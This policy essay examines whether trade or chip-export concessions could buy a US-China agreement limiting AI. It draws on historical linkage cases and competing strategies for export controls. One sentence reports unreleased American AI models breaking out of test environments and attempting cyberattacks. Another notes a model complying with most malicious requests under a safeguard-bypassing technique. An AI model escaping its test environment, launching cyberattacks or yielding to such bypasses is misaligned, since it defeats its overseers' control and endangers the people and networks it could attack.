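Tollison and Willett took their case for mutually beneficial linkage from the economics of exchange, in which two people both gain by swapping goods they value differently. Trading concessions works this way only if each side cares more about a different issue. If Washington and Beijing both care most about AI, concessions on farm goods will do little to balance a concession on AI. A government that expects a very large loss on one issue may also want to keep that issue out of a package, so that it can refuse a deal on it without giving up gains elsewhere. China may have this reason for keeping AI limits out of the trade talks.

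Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that negotiators' choice of which issues to include can decide the outcome. Adding an issue can create deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also eliminate all such deals, or let the stronger side take more. President Nixon added an issue to take more from Japan, which accepted limits on its textile exports after he linked them to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation.

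Adding an issue can destroy a deal, as the invented numbers from the first section show. A cap on AI training combined with looser chip controls left each country 2 better off. Suppose Congress then insists on a further Chinese concession that would leave the United States 1 better off and China 3 worse off. The whole package would leave the United States 3 better off and China 1 worse off, so China would refuse, and both would lose a deal they had wanted.

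Adding issues also requires more officials and more information, and gives talks more ways to stall, so negotiators sometimes do better by removing one. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that both of these pioneering papers stressed such transaction costs.

### Did offers of trade help to form alliances?

Researchers long had trouble testing whether linkage works, because archives preserve signed treaties much better than records of failed talks. Signed treaties alone cannot show whether an offer of trade helped, since the same offer may have failed just as often in other talks. Poast searched diplomatic histories for alliance negotiations that had collapsed and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. He chose alliances because governments usually negotiate them separately from trade, so an offer that combines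 the two is probably a deliberate bargaining move.

The full dataset covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each involving at least one European state. Of these, 181 produced an alliance. Only 20 of the 308 included a recorded economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. In one failed case from 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's request to open those colonies to trade in return.

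In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast compared negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. He matched them on features such as the size of the armed forces and whether the states shared a border. He estimated that an economic offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

The true effect is probably smaller. Historians may have left out some offers made in talks that failed, which would make trade offers look more successful than they were. After allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points. The estimate also rests on only a dozen trade offers, and matching cannot correct for factors the histories don't record, such as how badly each government wanted the alliance. Negotiators may have offered trade mainly to partners who were already likely to sign.

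The same method gives the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. That estimate rests on even fewer cases and may be badly wrong. But a plausible reason for the difference is that few European governments valued freer trade before Britain and France signed their commercial treaty of 1860. A trade offer helps only if the other side wants it, and Beijing's lack of interest in Nvidia's H200 chips suggests the same problem today.

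Poast (2013) tested whether linkage also makes governments keep their promises in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* He looked at buffer states, which are risky to defend because they lie between two rivals. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. But states may have put trade provisions into alliances they already meant to honour, in which case the provisions would explain less of the difference.

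These findings are encouraging for linkage in general, but they transfer poorly to AI. Allies promise to fight on the same side without giving up any weapons, and trade between them strengthens a friend. The United States and China would each be limiting itself to the benefit of a rival.

### Détente and the Jackson-Vanik amendment

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to reduce tensions, a policy known as détente. In May 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. In October they signed a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who ran his foreign policy, hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to show restraint elsewhere.

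Congress then attached a condition of its own. In 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a very high exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to leave the country. Senator Henry Jackson responded with an amendment to the trade bill that linked tariff status and American credits to freer emigration, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Congress wanted to limit the Soviet government's control over its own citizens, and the amendment did not concern weapons.

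Kissinger now had to negotiate with Senator Jackson as well as with Moscow. According to the State Department history of the period, Congress, and Jackson in particular, often limited Kissinger's freedom to set the course of détente. On 18 October 1974 the two men exchanged letters describing what they expected the Soviet Union to do, and Jackson's letter set a benchmark of 60,000 exit visas a year. Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter rejecting this account of Soviet intentions. Kissinger did not tell the senators, who learned of the letter when Moscow published it on 18 December. President Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975. On 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force.

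The Soviet government could not have counted on the reward even if it had cooperated. Ford would first have had to waive the amendment, and either house of Congress could then have vetoed the trade agreement within 90 legislative days, according to a document in the Ford Library. The tariff status would have begun with an 18-month trial. Jackson claimed Ford had assured him that he would halt the trial if Moscow acted in bad faith, according to *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA.

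People disagreed at the time about why Moscow refused. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* reports that more than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming a new limit on loans from the US Export-Import Bank rather than the amendment. They had reason to defend the amendment because they wanted to emigrate, but the limit did make the agreement worth less to Moscow. JTA's *Jackson Says Soviet Action Will Not Diminish Efforts for Freedom* reports that Senator Clifford Case thought the refusal reflected a struggle inside the Soviet leadership. A journal article, *Jackson–Vanik Amendment and Development of Soviet-American Relations in 1972-1975*, argues that Jackson and the Kremlin each had clear concessions to make, but that the Watergate scandal had left the White House too weak to bring them together.

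Gromyko's letter is the best evidence that the amendment itself mattered. A government can quietly let more people leave much more easily than it can be seen obeying a foreign legislature. The loan limit may then have been decisive, because it removed much of the benefit of complying. Whatever the causes, the condition did not achieve its purpose in the short run. Jewish emigration had already begun to fall from about 35,000 in 1973, and was only about 13,000 in 1975.

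Jackson, however, opposed Ford's offer to revise the law, arguing that this would reward a Soviet breach of good faith, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*. But Congress was also slow to reward good behaviour, keeping the amendment after Moscow freed emigration in 1987 and leaving Russia subject to it until December 2012.

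The arms talks continued through all this. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) documents further negotiations on nuclear weapons in 1975, alongside talks about American grain and Soviet oil. Each side wanted limits on the other's missiles, so both had a reason to keep talking without a trade agreement.

An AI deal could meet the same trouble in Congress. Some lawmakers are already trying to block sales of Blackwell chips through the AI Overwatch Act. If a deal needed new legislation, members could add conditions on human rights or Taiwan. Beijing might then prefer no deal to the package that Bessent and He Lifeng had carefully balanced.

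### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required most members to give up nuclear weapons permanently and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. In return, they were to get peaceful nuclear technology and an eventual end to the nuclear powers' own arsenals. Five countries could keep their weapons in the meantime, including China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. China denounced the treaty for years as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, but joined in 1992 as one of those five.

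The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's limit on the spread of nuclear weapons has held up well. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the promised technology. Many members did not want a bomb, or relied on an ally that had one. Threats also mattered. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the mid-1970s, the United States warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and American support for South Korea's nuclear power programme. South Korea dropped the plan, since it depended on American troops for its defence and could hardly refuse.

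Offering peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on weapons was risky, because the technology can also help a country make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's members were receiving similar help. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on conditions for such sales. The problem would be worse with chips, because a chip that trains a permitted AI model can train a forbidden one equally well, whereas a power reactor is a poor tool for making bombs.

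The nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members have complained about this for decades. Nearly all of them have stayed anyway, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. A vague promise was apparently enough for countries that gained from their neighbours' restraint, but it would probably not be enough for China, which sees itself as a competitor for first place.

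### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty, shows more clearly than any arms agreement how trade restrictions can support a limit. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling to them. As membership grew, countries that stayed out had fewer countries to trade them with.

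Poorer countries that joined could also delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had held out for such help, so the donors set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Beijing accepted a limit on an industry in this case after others offered to pay, though refrigerants matter far less to national power than AI does.

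Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and the world has almost stopped making the chemicals it first restricted. The money helped because it paid factories to replace the chemicals, so each payment reduced the activity the treaty limited. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes they could sell, so countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators. A country that gives up frontier AI has no obvious substitute for it.

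Scientists could detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol from abroad by sampling the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace there. Air samples showed that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the protocol, were rising again after about 2013. Researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public and Chinese authorities cracked down.

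The trade restrictions would be easier to copy than the monitoring. A coalition could refuse to sell AI chips to countries that rejected its limits, as the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It proposes. But the largest producers were already in the Montreal treaty when its trade restrictions began. If an AI coalition began without China, its restrictions would effectively be today's export controls, and Beijing would have little reason to see them differently.

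### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of up to 3.67%. Weapons usually need about 90%. It also cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb had risen from two or three months to about a year.

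Iran had to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantle equipment before the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions. They did so in January 2016, once international inspectors had confirmed the work. If Iran broke the terms, any one of the other governments could start a process to restore United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return.

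The exchange worked while both sides kept to it. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States anyway and began restoring American sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. European governments tried to preserve some trade, and Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

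Everyone involved could have foreseen that the United States might withdraw. President Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty because he had no prospect of winning a two-thirds majority. In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel such a deal. The agreement included a procedure for punishing Iran if it cheated, but Iran's only real answer to an American withdrawal was to resume enrichment. Foreign companies also saw the risk, and many were slow to invest, so even before 2018 Iran received less from the agreement than it had expected.

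### Which case is closest?

| Case | Relative power | Ease of observing compliance | Did the payment strengthen the restricted activity? | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Détente | Near equals in nuclear weapons; a weaker Soviet economy | Easy to count emigrants; satellites could count missile launchers | No, for emigration | Trade agreement never took effect; arms talks continued |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear powers and mostly weaker states | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Sometimes | In force since 1970; one announced withdrawal |
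| Montreal Protocol | Rich producers and poorer states | Good, from trade records and air samples | No, it paid for substitutes | In force since 1989, and stricter over time |
| Iran agreement | One regional power facing six larger ones | Good, with constant inspection | Not directly, though Iran could spend the money on its armed forces | Broke down after a change of US president |
| Chips or tariffs for an AI limit | Near equals, each able to hurt the other's industry | Poor without inspection of data centres | Chips would; lower tariffs hardly | Untested |

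The Iran agreement is the closest comparison for a deal that would exchange economic concessions for a limit on AI. It set numerical limits on an advanced technology with both civilian and military uses, and it depended on inspectors and on the next American president. It shows that a government will limit a technology it prizes in return for economic relief, at least for a few years. Chinese negotiators could also easily cite the American withdrawal in 2018 as a precedent, especially as the president who ordered it is in office again.

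The most serious problem with the comparison to Iran is the difference in bargaining power. Six larger countries, including China, jointly put pressure on Iran, which could not do similar damage to their economies. China could answer sanctions by stopping shipments of magnets, and the United States has no comparable coalition behind it. Iran was also the only party that accepted nuclear limits. China would almost certainly refuse a cap that did not also bind American companies, so the United States would be giving up some of its own AI development as well as making concessions in exchange for Chinese restraint.

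What Washington offers in return also matters. Lower tariffs would resemble the sanctions relief that Iran received, while advanced chips would be more like the reactor that Canada supplied to India.

Détente is closer to the AI case in its balance of power, and it is the least encouraging of the four cases about what trade can achieve. The American offer failed to secure even a change in emigration policy, which would have done little to weaken the Soviet Union militarily. The missile limits rested on a simpler exchange, in which each country accepted limits because the other did. If the United States and China ever limit AI, they may well do it for the same reason, with trade concessions compensating whichever side gains less from the limits.

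## Should chip controls be tightened or relaxed to get an AI agreement?

American specialists who want China to accept AI limits disagree about chip export controls. Some would tighten them until China has no hope of catching up. Others would threaten to tighten them unless China agrees to a deal. Still others would ease them in exchange for a deal, or keep them out of the AI talks. The news site Domino Theory described part of this split in May 2026, after reports that Trump and Xi might open an AI dialogue. The specialists disagree largely about facts, especially how far the controls can hold China back and how China reacts to them.

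### Tighten first

McGuire, writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, argued roughly as follows:

1. Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about dangers it shares with Washington, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.
2. As long as it thinks it can catch up, and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, it won't accept and keep limits that constrain it.
3. Stricter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, because Chinese companies still depend on American computing power.
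4. With a lead that wide, China would want limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating.

He concludes that Washington should close every gap in the controls now and negotiate limits later. In the meantime he would accept a dialogue confined to safety, mainly to build relationships. He thinks it reckless to rely on an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's mind, although by his account American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before that crisis and agreed a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of it.

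Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo published on the day Trump and Xi met, recommends much the same controls for a somewhat different reason. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of foreign data centres, and leads China by 12 to 24 months. China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a model that American companies release in 2028, so democracies have time to write rules for it. In the other, China is only a few months behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

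A wide lead would therefore make American AI safer even if China never signed an agreement. The race models described earlier give this part of the argument some support, since a leader with a comfortable margin in those models can be more cautious. Anthropic also claims that the prospects for safety talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but gives much less evidence for this. Bessent's similar remark in May, that Washington could hold talks because it was in the lead, doesn't explain why Beijing would make concessions.

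Researchers associated with the Institute for Progress also want the United States to extend its lead, both to gain time and to negotiate from a stronger position. But *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, combines this with diplomacy and research on verification, so that an agreement would be possible if both sides wanted one.

Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper cooperation on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thought that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks harder. The Chinese reaction partly supports him. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized Anthropic for urging Washington to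 slow China down instead of advocating dialogue.

Drawing on his years in arms control, McGuire recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the United States had developed coded locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It cooperated quietly with Moscow on the locks even though the two were bitter opponents, because each was safer if nobody could steal the other's weapons. Chinese scientists might likewise compare tests for dangerous AI with American ones while their government protested about chips. But the locks did not reduce either country's arsenal, so they are a better precedent for sharing safety methods than for limiting AI development.

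### Threaten, then trade

Goldstein and Salib published their proposal in October 2026, after unreleased American models had broken out of test environments and attempted cyberattacks. They assume that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

The obvious way to slow Chinese AI is to restrict its access to computing power. McGuire would impose such restrictions first and then negotiate from the wider lead they produced. Washington could instead threaten restrictions and hold back if China agreed to the deal. If China will never accept second place, the deal has to leave it a realistic chance of catching up. A common ceiling would allow that, but a freeze would keep the US ahead.

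Suppose Washington announced that it would ban companies from servicing the chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories unless both countries capped their largest training runs by a set date. If China agreed, the servicing would continue, and American companies would have to obey the cap too. If China refused, its factories would gradually produce fewer usable chips. The ban would need Dutch and Japanese help.

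In the earlier worked example, a threat that cut China's chance of drawing level without a deal from 30% to 15% would not make China accept a freeze. But China would accept any limit that left it at least an 8% chance, compared with 22% without the threat. So a threat too weak to force China to accept second place could still get the United States better terms.

Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would carry out the threat. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *The Stalemate Summit* said that a choke point "is not worth very much" to a government that lacks the political will to use it and keep using it, and cited Trump's tariffs as an example. Trump's reversals over the H20 and H200 chips show the same weakness. Beijing also knows that stopping magnet exports for a few weeks helped win concessions in 2025. Congress could make the threat more credible by writing it into law, but the president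 would then find it harder to withdraw the threat when China complied.

William Norris of Texas A&M University has a framework for when economic pressure might work. As Charlie Andrade, a student, summarises it in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), the target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls over the past decade met none of these conditions.

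A threat over AI chips has the advantage that China has few substitutes for American ones. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. The threat is weaker because the United States also needs Chinese goods, including the magnets its factories depend on. Goldstein and Salib's best reply to their critics concerns the size of the demand. No amount of economic pain is likely to make a government give up something it regards as vital to its survival, but China would concede much less by accepting a limit that binds both countries than by accepting permanent inferiority.

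Washington has fewer new restrictions to threaten China with than it had a year ago. Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and the November rule already restricts large rentals abroad. The main threats left are restrictions on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. Officials could also tie the licences that foreign data centres need by 17 February 2027 to an AI limit, granting them generously if China accepted the limit and refusing them if it didn't. No American official appears to have proposed this.

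### Relax in exchange

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls at first but began to doubt them in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite them. A book tour in China in 2026 added to his doubts. He told The Wire China that the controls had slowed China a little but left it only six months behind. He worries more about criminals and terrorists obtaining powerful models, which both governments want to prevent. He also thinks Beijing is right to see the controls as an act of aggression. If removing or loosening them would secure a safety pact, he said, "that would be a trade worth considering".

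Mallaby would begin talks with the controls still in place and would not give them up unilaterally. Under the pact he proposes, each government would review new models before release and control how companies released them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Companies could no longer publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. He expects other countries to follow, because none has a complete AI industry independent of the United States and China.

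A limit on releasing AI models would still let companies build stronger ones for their own use. China would give up much less than under a cap on training, so Washington should not have to concede as much in return. China may adopt part of the limit without an agreement. The head of one Chinese company told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer the company could keep publishing its weights. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that Beijing was moving towards requiring the most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users.

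If Beijing does that for its own reasons, the United States has less need to offer chips in exchange. When an interviewer suggested this to Mallaby, he replied that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but let its companies release the weights abroad, where the model would mainly threaten Western networks. The two countries would still lack common safety standards.

McGuire thinks Mallaby is offering far too much. He told Mallaby on the podcast that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead. He also expects the chip shortage to hurt China more each year, because each new generation of models needs more computing power. If he is right, selling chips now would give up leverage just before it became most useful.

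The United States has so far gained little from China in return for chip sales. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Trump secured the Busan truce without offering chips, then approved H200 sales six weeks later and apparently received nothing from China for it. It added that Beijing had signalled that it would make buyers keep using Huawei's products. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claimed that China didn't even want the chips.

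Chinese companies want American chips. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But Beijing has held its companies back from buying them. It might therefore be more interested in an offer that protected Huawei's market, for example by limiting how many American chips each company could buy.

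AI Frontiers suggests a compromise: Washington would sell China chips about as good as China's own and cap the number, to preserve a fixed American advantage. That would probably rule out the H200, which has a little under half the processing power of Nvidia's newer chips, while McGuire puts Huawei's best chip at about a fifth of the performance of Nvidia's best. The compromise would make chip sales safer, but it would also give China less reason to agree to limits on AI, because China can already make similar chips. The offer would still have some value because Huawei cannot make enough of them.

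Mallaby's pact would also be hard to draft. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told him that a nuclear weapon is easy to distinguish from a civilian reactor, but that dangerous and legitimate uses of AI overlap. If each model were reviewed before release, the treaty would not have to list every forbidden use, but the two governments would still have to agree on which test results should block a release.

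### Keep the subjects apart

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) rejects any exchange of chips for safety. He argues that people can misuse a powerful model anywhere, whichever country built it, and that neither government can contain the worst dangers alone, so each has a reason to cooperate without concessions from the other. He concludes that the two should limit their talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them.

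For example, officials could compare ways of organising red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. The officials would not share specialised biological knowledge or the exact prompts that extract sensitive data. Singer wants the US government to involve American AI companies, partly so that its negotiators don't give away secrets by accident.

Others value a separate dialogue for different reasons. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that talks let the United States see where Chinese AI is succeeding, failing, and vulnerable (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remarks might make Chinese officials less forthcoming. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls for the September dialogue to take up pacing itself.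 Pacing would be much harder to separate from trade, because China would have to give something up to slow down but not to compare test methods.

McGuire doubts that talks alone will change China's incentives. Singer replies that China's view of the danger has already begun to change. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Beijing has so far agreed only to talk, but if it came to fear a disaster enough, it might accept limits without getting anything in return, as the follower does in one version of the worked example.

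Each government can refuse to offer trade concessions in exchange for AI cooperation, but it can't stop the other from bringing up chips. The Biden administration discovered this when it tried to keep the subjects apart. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former official recalls that China at first gave the proposal for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. At the talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side complained about chips. Bessent and He Lifeng now handle both subjects, so keeping the two separate depends largely on their restraint.

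McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, but he would tighten the controls at the same time. Beijing is unlikely to accept that the two are separate. If Washington announces a new chip rule the same week as a safety meeting, Chinese officials will probably see both as parts of one policy, even if export controls are not on the agenda.

Technical specialists could keep the subjects apart more easily than political leaders can. American and Chinese engineers already work together on an international committee that writes AI standards. Andrade suggests that this committee could define how to measure dangerous capabilities. Under his proposal, the American testing centre and its Chinese counterpart would then agree on definitions for three prohibitions: AI systems could not improve themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks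 on their own. A standards committee could keep meeting even if Bessent and He cancelled a trade session. But only governments could make its tests compulsory, and chips would probably come up again once they tried.

### What would make limits acceptable to China?

No Chinese official appears to have published a list of conditions for accepting AI limits. When Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry confirmed the new AI dialogue in May, he said only that it would help AI contribute to human civilisation and the common welfare. Chinese scholars and state media give a better idea of what Beijing might require.

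Scholars at Fudan University take the terms of a possible AI pause seriously, even though they distrust Anthropic, the company proposing it. A governance centre at the university examined the proposal and said that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. It added that the arrangement would not be viable unless both the United States and China took part. But the centre also reads the proposal as part of Anthropic's long-term political strategy. In a separate analysis, Fudan University argues that the policies in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot be separated entirely from the company's commercial interests.

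The experts quoted by Global Times in September wanted more coordination between major economies and "open, inclusive governance", Sputnik reports. They warned that American zero-sum thinking could split the world's AI supply chain. These statements are too vague for a negotiating position, but they suggest that the experts, unlike Singer and McGuire, regard access to chips as part of AI governance.

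These views and the objections to Amodei's plan described earlier suggest that China would want any limit to bind American companies equally and from the same date. It would also want to help write the rules and to have verification in both countries. It would object strongly if Washington tightened chip controls at the same time. It is unclear whether China would also insist on looser controls, because no American government has offered it an equal limit without new restrictions. Washington could make that offer without loosening chip controls, and China's response would show what further concessions, if any, were needed.

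### The disagreements about facts

Each strategy depends on different assumptions about China.

| Strategy | Can controls hold China back? | How does China respond to pressure? | How seriously does it take the shared danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten first | By 18 to 24 months | It bargains once it can't catch up | Too little to accept limits now |
| Threaten, then trade | Enough to make a threat frightening | It bargains to avoid the harm | Too little to slow down without pressure |
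| Relax in exchange | Only slightly | It resents the controls and cooperates less | Enough to keep a pact if the terms are good |
| Keep the subjects apart | The answer matters less | It uses safety talks to complain about chips | Enough to cooperate without payment |

**Can China be held back?** Figures from the Institute for Progress allow a rough check of McGuire's estimate. Ending distillation completely would set China back about six and a half months, and cutting off all rented and smuggled chips would set it back about two and a half more. Adding both to his starting point of eight months gives a lead of about 17 months, just below his lower figure, but only if enforcement is almost perfect. For the lead to reach 24 months, the American advantage in computing power would have to double about two more times.

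McGuire has grounds for expecting at least part of that increase. By his reading of Huawei's plans, its best chip will go from about five times worse than Nvidia's to 17 times worse in two years. An analysis cited in Anthropic's memo expects Huawei's total output to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Another study in the same memo gives him less support. It estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector, which the institute's rule of thumb converts to a lead of only about 11 months. The two are hard to compare because the study measures countries and the institute measures leading companies, but the evidence seems to support a lead of about a year better than one of two years.

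Mallaby also questions whether a longer lead would matter much. He thinks a country six months behind could compensate by adopting AI faster in business and the armed forces. McGuire accepts this for a short lead but not for one of 18 to 24 months. He has also said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If Chinese companies keep pace through 2028 without large supplies of American chips, the case for tightening first will be much weaker.

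China has answered American restrictions with its own, first on rare earths and more recently on AI models. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models while the US moved towards banning Chinese models from government systems. The two governments have kept talking despite this pressure. China agreed to the 2024 Geneva meeting despite the chip controls, and Xi discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days after the November rule. This weakens Triolo's objection for leaders' meetings, but it is little evidence about technical cooperation, which needs more openness than a summit does. China has also made no concessions on AI development, so these events don't show that pressure produces them.

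Pressure might also make China race harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if that claim becomes widely accepted. The effect of pressure is hard to test because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

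**How seriously does China take the danger?** Mallaby had about 30 conversations about AI during eight days in China, and people often raised safety without being asked. He admits this was not a survey, and his own translator warned him that only an elite shared the concern and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. But official activity has grown. By Andrade's count, Beijing published as many national standards on AI safety between January and June 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024.

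The record of Chinese companies is less reassuring. According to Anthropic, which competes with them, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American government testers found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese scientists and officials could still be sincerely concerned about AI risks despite these weak safeguards, just as the leaders of American companies warn of catastrophe while their companies continue to race.

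The evidence of Chinese concern also relates mostly to misuse and testing, which supports Singer's proposal for narrow talks and perhaps Mallaby's for controls on release. There is much less evidence that Beijing fears advanced AI enough to slow its development, and Gao Wen's remarks in December suggest that it does not.

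## Could each side trust the other to keep a linked agreement?

No court could enforce a deal between Washington and Beijing, so even if they found terms that suited both, each would have to believe that the other would still want to keep them a year later. That is hardest to believe when the other side receives its benefits early and those benefits make it stronger, as AI chips would.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight costly wars when some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

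Preventive war is his main example. A rising state promises its weakening rival that it will make only modest demands. The rival doesn't believe this, because the rising state will be able to insist on more once it is stronger. If the rival expects to lose a lot of power and a war would not do it too much harm, it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Neither state has misread the other's intentions, so friendlier talks would not help.

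States also bargain over things that would strengthen one side in later bargaining. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. AI chips are like those islands, because obtaining them would strengthen China in the next round of bargaining.

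Two countries can't both hold first place in AI, but Fearon noted that states can usually use side payments or links to other issues to settle disputes over things they cannot divide. Powell (2006) argued that such disputes are really commitment problems too.

### Paying with chips

In the earlier invented example, a freeze on AI development leaves the follower 6.5 worse off and the leader 14.5 better off. Suppose the leader compensates the follower with chips that are worth 10 to the follower for ordinary business, such as running existing models, and that providing them leaves the leader 10 worse off. As before, the leader then has 68.4 and the follower 29.6 while both keep to the freeze, compared with 63.9 and 26.1 without a deal.

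However, the follower could also use the chips to train stronger models. If they would raise its chance of catching up from 30% to 60%, each side's outside option changes:

- **Leader:** 0.9 × (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50) = 55.8
- **Follower:** 0.9 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50) = 34.2

The follower would now rather leave with 34.2 than stay with 29.6. If the follower left, the leader would have 55.8, down from 63.9 at the start, even before subtracting the cost of the chips.

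The follower could instead demand another 4.6 to stay in the agreement. The leader would agree, because a collapse would be far worse, but would end up with 63.8, slightly less than if it had never made a deal. A leader that foresees this will not send the chips, so neither side gets the deal it wanted.

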